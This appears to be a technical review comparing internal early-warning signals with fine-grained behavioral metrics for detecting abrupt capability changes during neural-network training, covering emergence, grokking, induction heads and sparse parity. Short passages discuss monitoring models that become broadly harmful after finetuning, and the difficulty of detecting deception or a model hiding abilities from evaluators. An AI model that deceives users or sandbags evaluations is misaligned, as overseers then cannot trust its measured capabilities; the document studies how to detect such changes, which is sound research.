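# Internal early warnings compared with fine-grained behavioral metrics of the same change in training

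## What is being compared, and how to measure a warning's lead

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights. At each training step, an algorithm runs the network on a batch of examples, computes how far its outputs are from the correct ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Networks learn most things gradually, but some abilities and faults seem to appear within a short stretch of training, after a long period in which tests did not detect them.

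Researchers have looked for early warnings of such changes in the network's weights, its gradients (the directions in which each training step pushes the weights) and its activations (the intermediate numbers it produces while processing an input). A number computed from any of these is an internal measure. A behavioral metric uses only the network's outputs, including the probabilities it gives to possible answers.

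Many studies report that an internal measure moved well before the behavior did. Most of them measure behavior by thresholded accuracy, the share of answers that are fully right. Because accuracy gives no credit for coming closer, it can stay near zero for most of a run while the network's answers steadily improve. Showing that an internal measure moves before accuracy therefore doesn't show that it moves before a finer behavioral metric. For much of this literature, it is still an open question how much of the reported warning time would remain if the internal measure were compared with a finer metric.

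### Accuracy, loss and log-probability

During training, engineers save copies of the weights at intervals. These copies, called checkpoints, let a researcher measure any property of the network at any saved moment after the run has ended. Most such measurements use held-out data, meaning examples that the training algorithm never used, because a network can do well on its training examples by memorizing them.

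A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The usual training error is the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the error is 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9, 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5, and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. The average error over held-out text is the held-out loss. Correct-answer log-probability is $\log p$ computed only on the right answers to a set of test questions, summed over the tokens when an answer has more than one.

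Both of these change whenever the model's probabilities change, while accuracy changes only when an answer goes from wrong to right. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) writes a pass-or-fail metric as $A = P(Z > \tau)$, where $Z$ is a continuous score and $\tau$ is the pass mark. Even if the scores rise smoothly, $A$ rises sharply when most of them cross the pass mark. This is the reasoning behind the claim that some "emergent" abilities of language models are artifacts of the metric.

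In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly early on but starts to answer held-out examples correctly only much later. Researchers see it almost exclusively in closed domains such as modular arithmetic, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. Grokking also provides the fullest demonstration of progress measures, which are quantities that improve gradually and that researchers hope will reveal a change before accuracy does. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for quantities defined on a model's internals, but the idea doesn't require this, and a log-probability can serve the same purpose.

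### Finer behavioral metrics

Several metrics give credit for coming closer to the right answer:

- Correct-answer log-probability, as above.
- The margin, which is the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the most likely wrong one.
- The Brier score, $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$, where $p_k$ is the probability given to option $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better.
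- The pass rate over many samples. The tester asks the same question hundreds or thousands of times and counts the right answers, so that a success rate of one in a thousand becomes visible.
- Loss on a narrow subset of examples, chosen because they call for the ability in question.

Continuous behavioral metrics are not interchangeable. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained language models of many sizes on 25 text collections and tested how well a small model's scores predict which collection will produce the better large model. At small sizes, the continuous metrics did as well as accuracy or better. On five of the ten tasks, though, the plain probability of the right answer beat both accuracy and the margin, which subtracts for probability placed on wrong answers. That experiment concerns model size rather than training time, but in both cases a researcher has to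 try several behavioral metrics to find the best one. The margin does well in other settings. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) reports that when a network learns a second task and forgets the first, its accuracy on the first collapses at the switch, while the margin decays gradually.

Narrow subsets matter because an average can hide a change. Zhao gives the example of a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions, where the total looks stagnant because one part gets worse while the other improves. Barez and colleagues describe an older remedy, the in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. This isolates what a model gains from more context. The score changes abruptly in a narrow window of training in which the overall loss shows only a small bump.

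Measuring behavior on subsets of the data can still miss a skill. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by the shape of their individual loss curves. The groups matched the digit positions. The skill of carrying a digit appeared as a group only when they split each change in loss into the parts due to movement along particular directions in weight space, a calculation that uses the network's internals. In this case, an internal measure recovered something that even single-example loss curves did not. It did not give an early warning, though, because the method groups whole curves and so needs a finished run.

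The line between internal and behavioral metrics is less clear than the definitions suggest. For instance, the restricted loss used for modular addition is computed on the network's outputs, but after a filter that only someone who has analyzed the network could design. Output probabilities are also hard to classify, because they come out of the model but require more access than text does. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes both log-probabilities and hidden activations as "grey-box" access, one level above sending queries and reading replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts the boundary between these two levels in the same place.

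Outsiders often cannot get log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, return them. OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models and Anthropic has never returned any, according to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*. A developer's post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return them either, though the older 2.5 Flash does. The company that trains the model can get the probabilities at every checkpoint at almost no cost. An outside evaluator who sees only text can measure only the pass rate, and has to pay for the samples.

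### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose a right answer has 10 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then $p^{10}$. Let $p$ start at 0.5 and rise by 0.05 every 1,000 training steps.

| Step | $p$ | Log-probability per token | Exact match, $p^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.69 | 0.10% |
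| 1,050 | 0.553 | −0.59 | 0.27% |
| 3,500 | 0.675 | −0.39 | 2.0% |
| 5,890 | 0.794 | −0.23 | 10% |
| 9,000 | 0.950 | −0.05 | 60% |

An analyst who dates the ability to when accuracy reaches 10% will put it at about step 5,890. Log-probability per token has been rising since the first step, and has gained 0.1 by about step 1,050. Suppose an internal alarm goes off at step 3,500. It leads the accuracy threshold by about 2,390 steps but trails the log-probability threshold by about 2,450. A paper that reports only the lead over accuracy will make the alarm look like a success.

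Someone without access to the probabilities could also improve on a short accuracy test by sampling more answers. Out of 10,000 sampled answers, about 10 would be right at the start and about 27 at step 1,050, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The example is set up to favor log-probability. The rise is steady and free of noise, and the threshold of 0.1 is arbitrary. In a real run, the log-probability of the right answer can climb because the model has learned that answers are numbers, or how long they tend to be, without getting any closer to the ability. An early rise is a useful warning only if it does not also appear in runs where the ability never develops.

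### Lead time, false alarms and added lead time

To compare warnings fairly, then, one needs three quantities. Let $T$ be the step at which the event happens and $a_m$ the step at which measure $m$ first crosses its alarm threshold. The lead time is

$$L_m = T - a_m,$$

which is positive for a warning and negative for an alarm that comes after the fact. The false-alarm rate is

$$F_m = \frac{\text{runs without the event in which } m \text{ fires}}{\text{all runs without the event}}.$$

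Lowering a threshold makes almost any alarm fire earlier and also makes it fire more often for no reason, so a lead time means little until the false-alarm rate stands next to it. Added lead time puts the two together. Set every threshold so that each measure has the same false-alarm rate $\alpha$, and compute

$$\Delta(\alpha) = L_{\text{internal}}(\alpha) - \max_b L_b(\alpha),$$

where $b$ runs over the behavioral metrics and, when there are many runs, each $L$ is a median. In the invented example the leads are 2,390 and 4,840 steps, so $\Delta$ is −2,450, on the assumption that the two alarms are equally prone to false alarms. A single run cannot settle that.

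The event must be defined as carefully as the alarm. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, uses the same definitions of lead and false-alarm rate and defines the event as the first crossing of a fixed behavioral criterion. An earlier criterion, half of each run's own maximum, failed when one run had an outlier late in training. Thresholds also have to be set in advance. Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it, and then apply that measure to checkpoints saved earlier in training. A threshold chosen with that hindsight can produce a lead that nobody watching the run could have had.

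Howe's experiment also shows why measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs designed for it. The ability being learned is induction, which lets a model continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. The internal measure tracks how strongly part of the first layer attends to the preceding token, a known building block of induction. In 15 runs where Howe had made induction impossible or useless, the alarm never fired. Howe then built a second artificial language in which attending to the preceding token is useful for other reasons, and blocked induction again. The alarm fired in all 10 of these runs. Requiring a graded behavioral signal at the same moment as the internal one brought the false alarms back to zero. The combined alarm had a median lead of 1,900 steps in the runs that learned induction.

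### Why a good detector can still warn late

Many papers score a detector by how well it separates good cases from bad ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't measure how early a warning comes. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that can matter. It studies alarms that run while a model writes, so it measures time in tokens rather than training steps, but the logic is the same.

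They chose a failure called the repetition loop, in which a model starts to repeat itself and continues until it reaches its length limit. They sampled 10 responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models, and marked the first token of the first loop as the onset. Each detector's threshold was the lowest one that triggered an alarm in at most 5% of healthy responses in a validation set. Their internal measure is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. They compared it with rules that use only the text, its length or the model's confidence in its own tokens.

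One of those rules flags a response when it hits the length limit. Every looping response hits the limit, so the rule has an AUROC of 0.999 on the model Apertus, but its median alarm comes 3,276 tokens after the loop began. The probe has nearly the same AUROC on the same responses, and its median alarm comes 172 tokens before the loop began. De Negri and colleagues also altered the scores within each response while keeping the highest value, which left the AUROC unchanged because it depends only on that value. About 95% of first alarms came before the loop began when they shuffled the scores, compared with 1 or 2% when they kept only the highest score.

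Their data also allow a rough estimate of how much lead time the probe adds. On Apertus, the earliest behavioral rule that caught at least 90% of the loops had a median alarm 148 tokens after onset, so the probe adds about 320 tokens. The same calculation gives about 370 tokens on Llama and about 50 on Mistral, though the probe's own median alarm on Mistral still comes 108 tokens after the loop starts.

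Two things weaken the comparison. First, the probes learned from labeled examples of loops, while the behavioral rules were fixed formulas with a few settings to tune. A classifier trained on the text or the token probabilities might have narrowed the gap. Second, on two sources of prompts held out from training, the probes on Llama and Mistral mostly fired after the onset.

In training runs, too, an alarm can rank runs accurately but give little warning. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed and compared the internal alarm with a threshold on the training loss. Both alarms ranked the runs equally well by when induction would arrive, with a rank correlation of 0.977 each. The internal alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction and the loss alarm a median of 50, even though Howe had picked the loss threshold with hindsight. This is better evidence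 for internal measures than a comparison with accuracy would be, because Howe defined the arrival of induction as a crossing in log-probability and because a graded behavioral signal that also rose beforehand did not help predict the timing.

An internal warning may also come no earlier than the change in behavior. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports on a monitor for models that turn broadly harmful after further training on a narrow set of bad examples. In 24 held-out runs, both the monitor's prediction and the observed rate of harmful answers crossed the 6% danger threshold. The prediction crossed first in four of these runs, second in four, and at the same time as the observed rate in the other 16, so the median lead was zero steps.

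## Sudden abilities in large language models and the claim that the metric creates them

The argument over accuracy and finer metrics began with comparisons between models of different sizes, rather than between checkpoints of one model. On some tests, language models score no better than chance up to a certain size, then improve steeply beyond it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

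"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" mostly plots scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On short arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, in the model with 13 billion weights. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at $10^{23}$ operations, in the model with 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while some trained with 3 to 5 times $10^{23}$ did much better. GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and they suspected that its architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM, with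 540 billion weights, later beat chance on the test without the architectural change they had suggested.

If jumps like these are real, behavioral metrics might all stay flat until the jump, and a measurement inside the network could be the only warning. If the jumps appear only because performance is scored by accuracy, log-probabilities would be enough to give warning.

### The likelihood curves in the first studies

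The first studies already included a finer metric. Many of the jumps come from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 contributors. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, which describes the collection, reports that accuracy on a task could rise sharply without a sharp change in the cross-entropy of the right answers. Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison on six BIG-bench tasks that looked emergent in LaMDA. They reasoned that if cross-entropy stayed flat wherever accuracy was flat, the small models weren't improving, and if it fell, accuracy was masking their progress. Cross-entropy fell on all six tasks, which supported the second explanation.

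In three of the tasks, the model writes out its answer: arithmetic, transliterating phonetic symbols and unscrambling words. On these tasks, cross-entropy falls as models grow to 27 billion weights, even though nearly all their answers are wrong. But cross-entropy starts to fall faster at the size where the error rate starts to fall, so something does change at the jump.

On the three multiple-choice tasks, the log-probability of the right answer rises as the models grow, but so does that of the wrong answers. Both can rise even though the options' probabilities sum to one, because larger models give fewer probabilities close to 0 or 1, and very small probabilities lower an average of logarithms the most. For example, on two questions with two options each, a model that puts 0.99 on the right option in one and on the wrong option in the other has an average log-probability of −2.31 for both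 right and wrong answers. A model that puts 0.5 on every option has a much higher average of −0.69 for both, but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In LaMDA, the averages for right and wrong answers separated only at the model size where accuracy rose, so tracking the gap between them would have given little more warning than tracking accuracy. The average for right answers alone showed a long, steady improvement, but this was at least partly because the models became less overconfident. One of the three tasks has only 32 examples, so its curves are noisy.

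### How a metric can make a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the observation into an explanation that makes predictions. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of weights $N$. Then the probability of getting one token right, and two ways of scoring an answer of $L$ tokens, are

$$p_N = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx p_N^{\,L} = e^{-L(N/c)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{edit distance} \approx L\,(1 - p_N),$$

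where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. Edit distance counts the tokens one would have to change, add or delete to reach the right answer. Accuracy compounds the per-token errors, as in the ten-token example above, while edit distance improves gradually. Two other things sharpen the jump. A test with few questions rounds small success rates down to zero, and when only a handful of large models exist the curve has no points in the middle. The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent. That is false, as the three say themselves, but the approximation matches the published curves well.

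They tested it on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit ones. They kept the models' outputs fixed and changed only the scoring. The ability to produce answers of four or five digits appeared suddenly when scored by accuracy, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by edit distance. They then generated more test questions and found that every model, even the smallest, beat chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts. For arithmetic, this is convincing evidence that the small models could sometimes answer correctly, even though they had seemed to lack the ability.

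The evidence from BIG-bench is weaker. At most five of the benchmark's 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In a hand-labeled list, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for over 92% of the emergent cases, but that percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics. The count of five rests on a score that divides the range of performance by the median step between neighboring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent despite the 70-point jump between the last two models.

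Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. They then deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, networks learned to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as network size increased. When the researchers instead counted the pictures whose error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability all at once.

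This proves that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular one. According to the paper, language models may well have emergent abilities, and only some of the claimed ones look like artifacts. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

Metrics that give partial credit can still show sudden jumps. Wei and colleagues rescored three written-answer tasks with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which reward stretches of text that match a reference answer, and the jumps remained. They took this as evidence against the metric explanation. But Schaeffer and colleagues later showed in simulations that BLEU and ROUGE also change steeply with the error per token. Raising that error from 5% to 10%, for example, can make ROUGE drop sharply. A metric shows gradual progress only if it changes roughly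 in proportion to the error per token.

### Whether a jump will come, and when

As early as 2022, alignment researchers drew opposite conclusions from the likelihood curves. The optimists thought developers could track the log-likelihood of a dangerous behavior, such as deceiving a user, across successive models and see it rise before any model behaved that way in practice. When challenged, they claimed only that this could predict whether a behavior would appear, not when.

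The skeptics asked which value on the smooth curve marks the jump, since the curve's shape doesn't indicate one. They also wanted to see the curves for tasks on which accuracy never rises. If those climb just as smoothly, a climbing curve is no evidence that a jump is coming. The hopeful side had shown a lead time but not a false-alarm rate, meaning how often the curve climbs on tasks where no jump follows.

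Part of the answer is that the location of the jump depends on both the curve and the rules of the test. If a model's preference for the right answer grows steadily, accuracy rises sharply when that preference exceeds the noise. If an answer has many parts, accuracy rises sharply when the model gets each part right often enough to complete the whole sequence. Under the independence assumption, 10% accuracy on a five-token written answer requires an average log-probability of $\ln(0.1)/5$, or −0.46 per token, while a fifty-token answer requires −0.046. Multiple-choice questions have no equally simple formula, because accuracy also depends on the wrong options. Trying to predict the jump from the small models' likelihoods and the scoring rule, without knowing the large models' scores, would settle much of the dispute.

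The two sides also disagreed about what a smooth curve implies about the network. The skeptics pointed out that induction heads, the components behind the copying ability in Howe's experiment, form abruptly and barely show in the overall loss. The other side replied that they show clearly in the loss on the right subset of text. However, it is hard to know the right subset beforehand. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point, citing a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, that for some tasks a smoothly improving metric is hard to find. This is probably the best general argument for internal measures, but it is much weaker if designing the internal measure takes the same hindsight.

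Log-likelihood is also difficult to apply to dangerous behaviors because it requires a fixed text to score. The probability of a particular deceptive sentence may rise just because the model has become more fluent, so a tester would have to compare it with the probabilities of equally fluent harmless sentences. For a behavior such as hiding an ability from evaluators, it is not obvious what text to score.

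### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the most relevant reply for training runs in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, because they followed checkpoints. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mix of English and Chinese text, up to 3 trillion tokens, and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against the training loss. For each benchmark, the scores of all three models fell on a single curve. On eight benchmarks, the scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school math problems in both languages), the scores stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2.

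Du's team then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. Both showed a turning point at about the same loss. The Brier score had been improving before that, but they argue that the early improvement doesn't show knowledge. Suppose there are four options and each is right equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Moving from the first to the second halves the Brier score without the model learning anything about any question. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge, and the models did not score that low until the loss reached the threshold.

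Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results of Schaeffer and colleagues, who had seen the jumps vanish under the Brier score. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks shown, so the smooth curves may mostly reflect the small models becoming less overconfident. This depends on a guess about how the earlier paper normalized its scores, but it fits the LaMDA curves in which right and wrong answers gained log-probability together.

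Other studies find jumps that are hard to explain by the use of accuracy as the metric. Snell and colleagues still saw jumps on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they used a metric based on probabilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists modular arithmetic, questions about chemical elements and two translation tasks among the cases where the metric explanation is weak. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous quantities at once, including word length and vocabulary. This is evidence of a real reorganization, but because the changes happen together, none of them can be used as an early warning of the others.

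What happens at the threshold is less clear. Part of the jump on MMLU may come from the model learning the format, which requires it to reply with the label of an option. If so, a metric that didn't depend on the format might have risen earlier. But Du's team point out that RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. They think MMLU is simply harder.

The training loss falls steadily on the way to 2.2, so a developer who knows that threshold can predict the jump without looking inside the network. But someone must already have trained a model past the threshold on the same text and with the same tokenization, because losses on different corpora aren't comparable. The method therefore can't predict when an ability that no model has yet shown will appear.

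### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A continuous metric can stay flat even while the performance it summarizes is changing. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 56 language models to MMLU's 14,042 questions and sorted the questions into ten levels of difficulty. They modified the Brier score so that it doesn't depend on how probability is spread over the wrong options. They divided the probability of the right option by the total for all the options, called the result $q$, and scored each answer as $-(q-1)^2$.

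Below the size at which MMLU accuracy takes off, performance on the easiest and hardest questions moved in opposite directions. As models grew, they did worse and then better on the hardest questions, and better, then worse, then better again on the easiest. The two trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began to rise for good. The same pattern appeared on five BIG-bench tasks. One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models were getting better at answering it as if the word "doesn't" were missing. They gave the option that would then be correct an average probability of 29%, and gave the actual correct option 18%.

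On this account, the models were changing all along, and a metric computed only from outputs could show it. Wu and Lo also use the pattern to forecast the rise in accuracy. Using only models below the threshold, they fit one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, extend both, average them and convert the result into accuracy. They report that this captures the rise on three benchmarks. However, they located the threshold by eye on the finished accuracy curve and graded difficulty by how the models below it performed. Some of the later recovery on hard questions could therefore be a selection effect. The models also come from many developers, so the result doesn't show that one model passes through the same stages during training.

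As in the DataDecide experiments, no single metric is best everywhere. On Persian questions, the modified Brier score rose smoothly where accuracy had jumped, but on MMLU and arithmetic it still rose sharply. Wu and Lo note that in a 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer and other researchers found that $q$ itself tracks training compute more closely than the Brier score does.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

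Most of these curves have one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, and found that the outcomes fell into two clusters. In one task, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some of the 200 seeds produced models that did this well and others produced models that failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually. Someone who trained only one model at each size would see a jump wherever a failed run was followed by a successful one at the next size.

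To check that accuracy was not creating the clusters, they replaced it with a continuous error, the loss on each answer's worst token, averaged over answers. The two clusters remained. But the worst token is a strict criterion, and averaging over tokens might have blurred the division. Their second experiment avoids this problem by also measuring the ordinary loss. They reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, in 80 random ways and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, one cluster of copies stayed near 0% accuracy because they did not answer in the required format, and another reached 25% or more. The ordinary loss on the answers also formed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster with $p < 0.001$.

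At 5% MMLU, the loss on the relevant questions even separated groups of copies that all had accuracy near zero. The training losses of the same 80 copies formed one smooth hump, so the overall loss did not show which copies had acquired the ability, whereas the loss on the relevant questions did. Zhao and colleagues measured only finished runs, so their results don't show how early in training this narrower loss would have separated the two groups. But their experiment provides a large set of otherwise identical runs in which the event sometimes fails to happen, which most studies of early warning lack.

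### Counting rare successes

A tester who measures the pass rate has to decide how many answers to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1-q)^n$. At a success rate of one in a thousand, an even chance of at least one success takes 693 attempts, and a 95% chance takes 2,995. A model with that success rate would score zero 82% of the time on a test with 200 questions and one attempt at each.

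Following a trend takes more attempts than detecting a single success. A tester needs about 23,500 attempts at each checkpoint to distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from two in a thousand, with the customary 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Log-probability gives a graded score from one pass over each question.

With PassUntil, a metric that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2023, the tester samples answers from a model until a set number are correct. If the $r$-th correct answer comes on attempt $K$, then $r/K$ estimates the success rate. Only the number of samples the tester can draw limits how small a rate the metric can measure. Wu and Lo credit it with showing gradual improvement with scale. It suits tasks where a program can check the answers and guessing almost never works, so it doesn't help with a four-option exam, where random guessing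 is right a quarter of the time.

Sampling has one advantage over log-probability. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of the right answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. Nobody can compute that sum for a large model, but the share of sampled answers that are correct estimates it directly.

### Forecasting a jump by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues attack the question of timing head-on. They describe accuracy on a task as a flat line followed by a slope,

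$$\text{accuracy} = A \cdot \max(E - \ell,\, 0) + B,$$

where $\ell$ is the model's pretraining loss, $B$ is the score before the jump, $A$ is the slope after it, and $E$ is the loss at which the jump begins. They found that fine-tuning a model on the task, meaning further training on examples of it, moves the jump to weaker models. The more examples they used, the further it moved. They model the position of the jump as $E(D) = k(\log D)^{a} + C$, where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $k$, $a$ and $C$ are fitted constants. After fitting this to many fine-tuned copies of weak models, they extend the curve down to the handful of examples that a prompt would contain. The result predicts where the jump will come in models that have had no fine-tuning on the task.

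They tested this on MMLU, school math, CommonsenseQA and a test of grammatical judgment, using checkpoints of the open model OpenLLaMA at 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. The predicted loss thresholds were within 0.1 of the true ones. In the best cases, the predictions required only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the jump occurs. For a model of fixed size, compute grows in proportion to training steps, so this would correspond to a forecast made a quarter of the way to the jump.

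The method is behavioral by the definition used here, since it measures only outputs. But it requires access to the weights and many extra training runs, so it needs no less access than an internal measure and may take far more compute. Its false-alarm rate is also unknown. Stronger open models had already shown the jump on all four benchmarks, so these benchmarks could not be used to test whether the method also predicts jumps that never happen. It might, because fine-tuning can teach a model something it would not have learned from its ordinary training.

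## Parity tasks: one where the loss hides progress and one where it does not

In the 2022 argument over likelihood curves, even the optimists made an exception for parity, agreeing that a network learning it can change steadily inside while the loss hardly moves. This makes parity the strongest early case for internal measures, because the continuous metric is flat too.

In the sparse parity task, each input is a string of $n$ random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them:

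$$y = \prod_{i \in S} x_i,$$

where $S$ is a fixed set of $k$ positions that the network has to discover. The label is +1 if an even number of those bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. With $n = 100$ and $k = 6$ there are about 1.2 billion possible sets. Partial knowledge is worth nothing. Someone who knows five of the six relevant bits still has to guess, because the sixth flips the label half the time.

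### Why the weights move while the loss stays flat

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that many kinds of network learn sparse parities, typically with a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in error. They show that the relevant weights grow throughout the plateau and that training does not find the right bits by random search.

The reason is easiest to see in a single neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the sum is high enough. Early in training, when the network's outputs are close to zero, the average update to weight $i$ is proportional to the average of $y\,x_i$, counting only examples that switch the neuron on. If bit $i$ is relevant, $x_i$ appears twice in that product and cancels because $x_i^2 = 1$, leaving a product of $k-1$ bits. If bit $i$ is irrelevant, nothing cancels and the product has $k+1$ bits. The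 neuron correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits, so the relevant weights get larger updates on average. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

For example, if a neuron starts as a plain majority vote over 101 bits and $k = 6$, the average push on a relevant weight is 19 times as large as on an irrelevant one. But the push on a relevant weight is still only about 0.00001, far below the noise in an ordinary batch of examples. Over a very large number of steps, the noise mostly cancels and the pushes accumulate.

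The output gains almost nothing from this at first, because it has to combine all $k$ bits. Barak and colleagues prove that, for one simplified network, the advantage over guessing is at most a product of $k$ factors, one for each relevant bit. The product is tiny while the factors are small and rises steeply as they approach 1.

Their progress measure is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training,

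$$\rho_t = \max_i |w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|.$$

The measure of weight movement climbs during the plateau, and computing it requires neither test examples nor knowledge of which bits matter. But noise also moves weights, so the measure would rise somewhat even in a network that is learning nothing, and its false-alarm rate has to be estimated from runs that fail. Barak and colleagues also found networks that learn parity with no plateau, so the plateau depends on the network as well as on the task.

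### How flat the loss really is

A toy calculation gives an idea of how much of the flatness comes from the size of the test set. Suppose the network has learned each relevant bit to strength $a$, meaning that its internal estimate of the bit has a correlation of $a$ with the true value, and suppose the errors are independent. If the output is the product of the estimates, its correlation with the label is $a^k$, and accuracy is $(1 + a^k)/2$. On $N$ test examples the standard error of a correlation near zero is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so detecting it at three standard errors takes

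$$N = \frac{9}{a^{2k}}$$

examples.

| Strength $a$ | Accuracy, $k=3$ | Examples needed, $k=3$ | Accuracy, $k=6$ | Examples needed, $k=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.05% | 9 million | 50.00005% | 9 trillion |
| 0.3 | 51.4% | 12,000 | 50.04% | 17 million |
| 0.5 | 56.3% | 576 | 50.8% | 37,000 |
| 0.7 | 67.2% | 77 | 55.9% | 650 |

Barak and colleagues estimated their curves on 8,192 examples. In the toy model, a test of that size can't detect progress until $a$ reaches 0.32 for $k = 3$, or 0.57 for $k = 6$. With six relevant bits, an internal measure proportional to $a$ would be more than halfway to its final value before the test detected progress.

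A larger test set would have shortened the plateau. Parity examples are easy to generate and the networks are small, so testing on 17 million examples is realistic. Testing on nine trillion is not, so the internal measure keeps a real advantage for larger $k$ and early in training. The loss hides progress partly because the test set is limited in size and partly because the signal shrinks as the $k$-th power of what the network has learned.

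The loss is also a poor behavioral metric here. If the network's probabilities are well calibrated, a correlation of $c$ with the label lowers the cross-entropy by only about $c^2/2$. At $a = 0.3$ and $k = 3$, the loss would fall by about 0.0004 from a starting value of 0.693. The curve would look flat on an ordinary plot, even though 12,000 examples could be enough to detect the correlation.

A tester can also compare the outputs with individual input bits instead of the label. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, trained a wide network on parity with $n = 100$ and $k = 6$, then measured how strongly its output probability correlated with each input bit. The correlations with the six relevant bits stood out clearly during the jump in accuracy, between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps, and faded with further training. This measure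 uses only outputs, and the tester doesn't have to know the relevant bits in advance.

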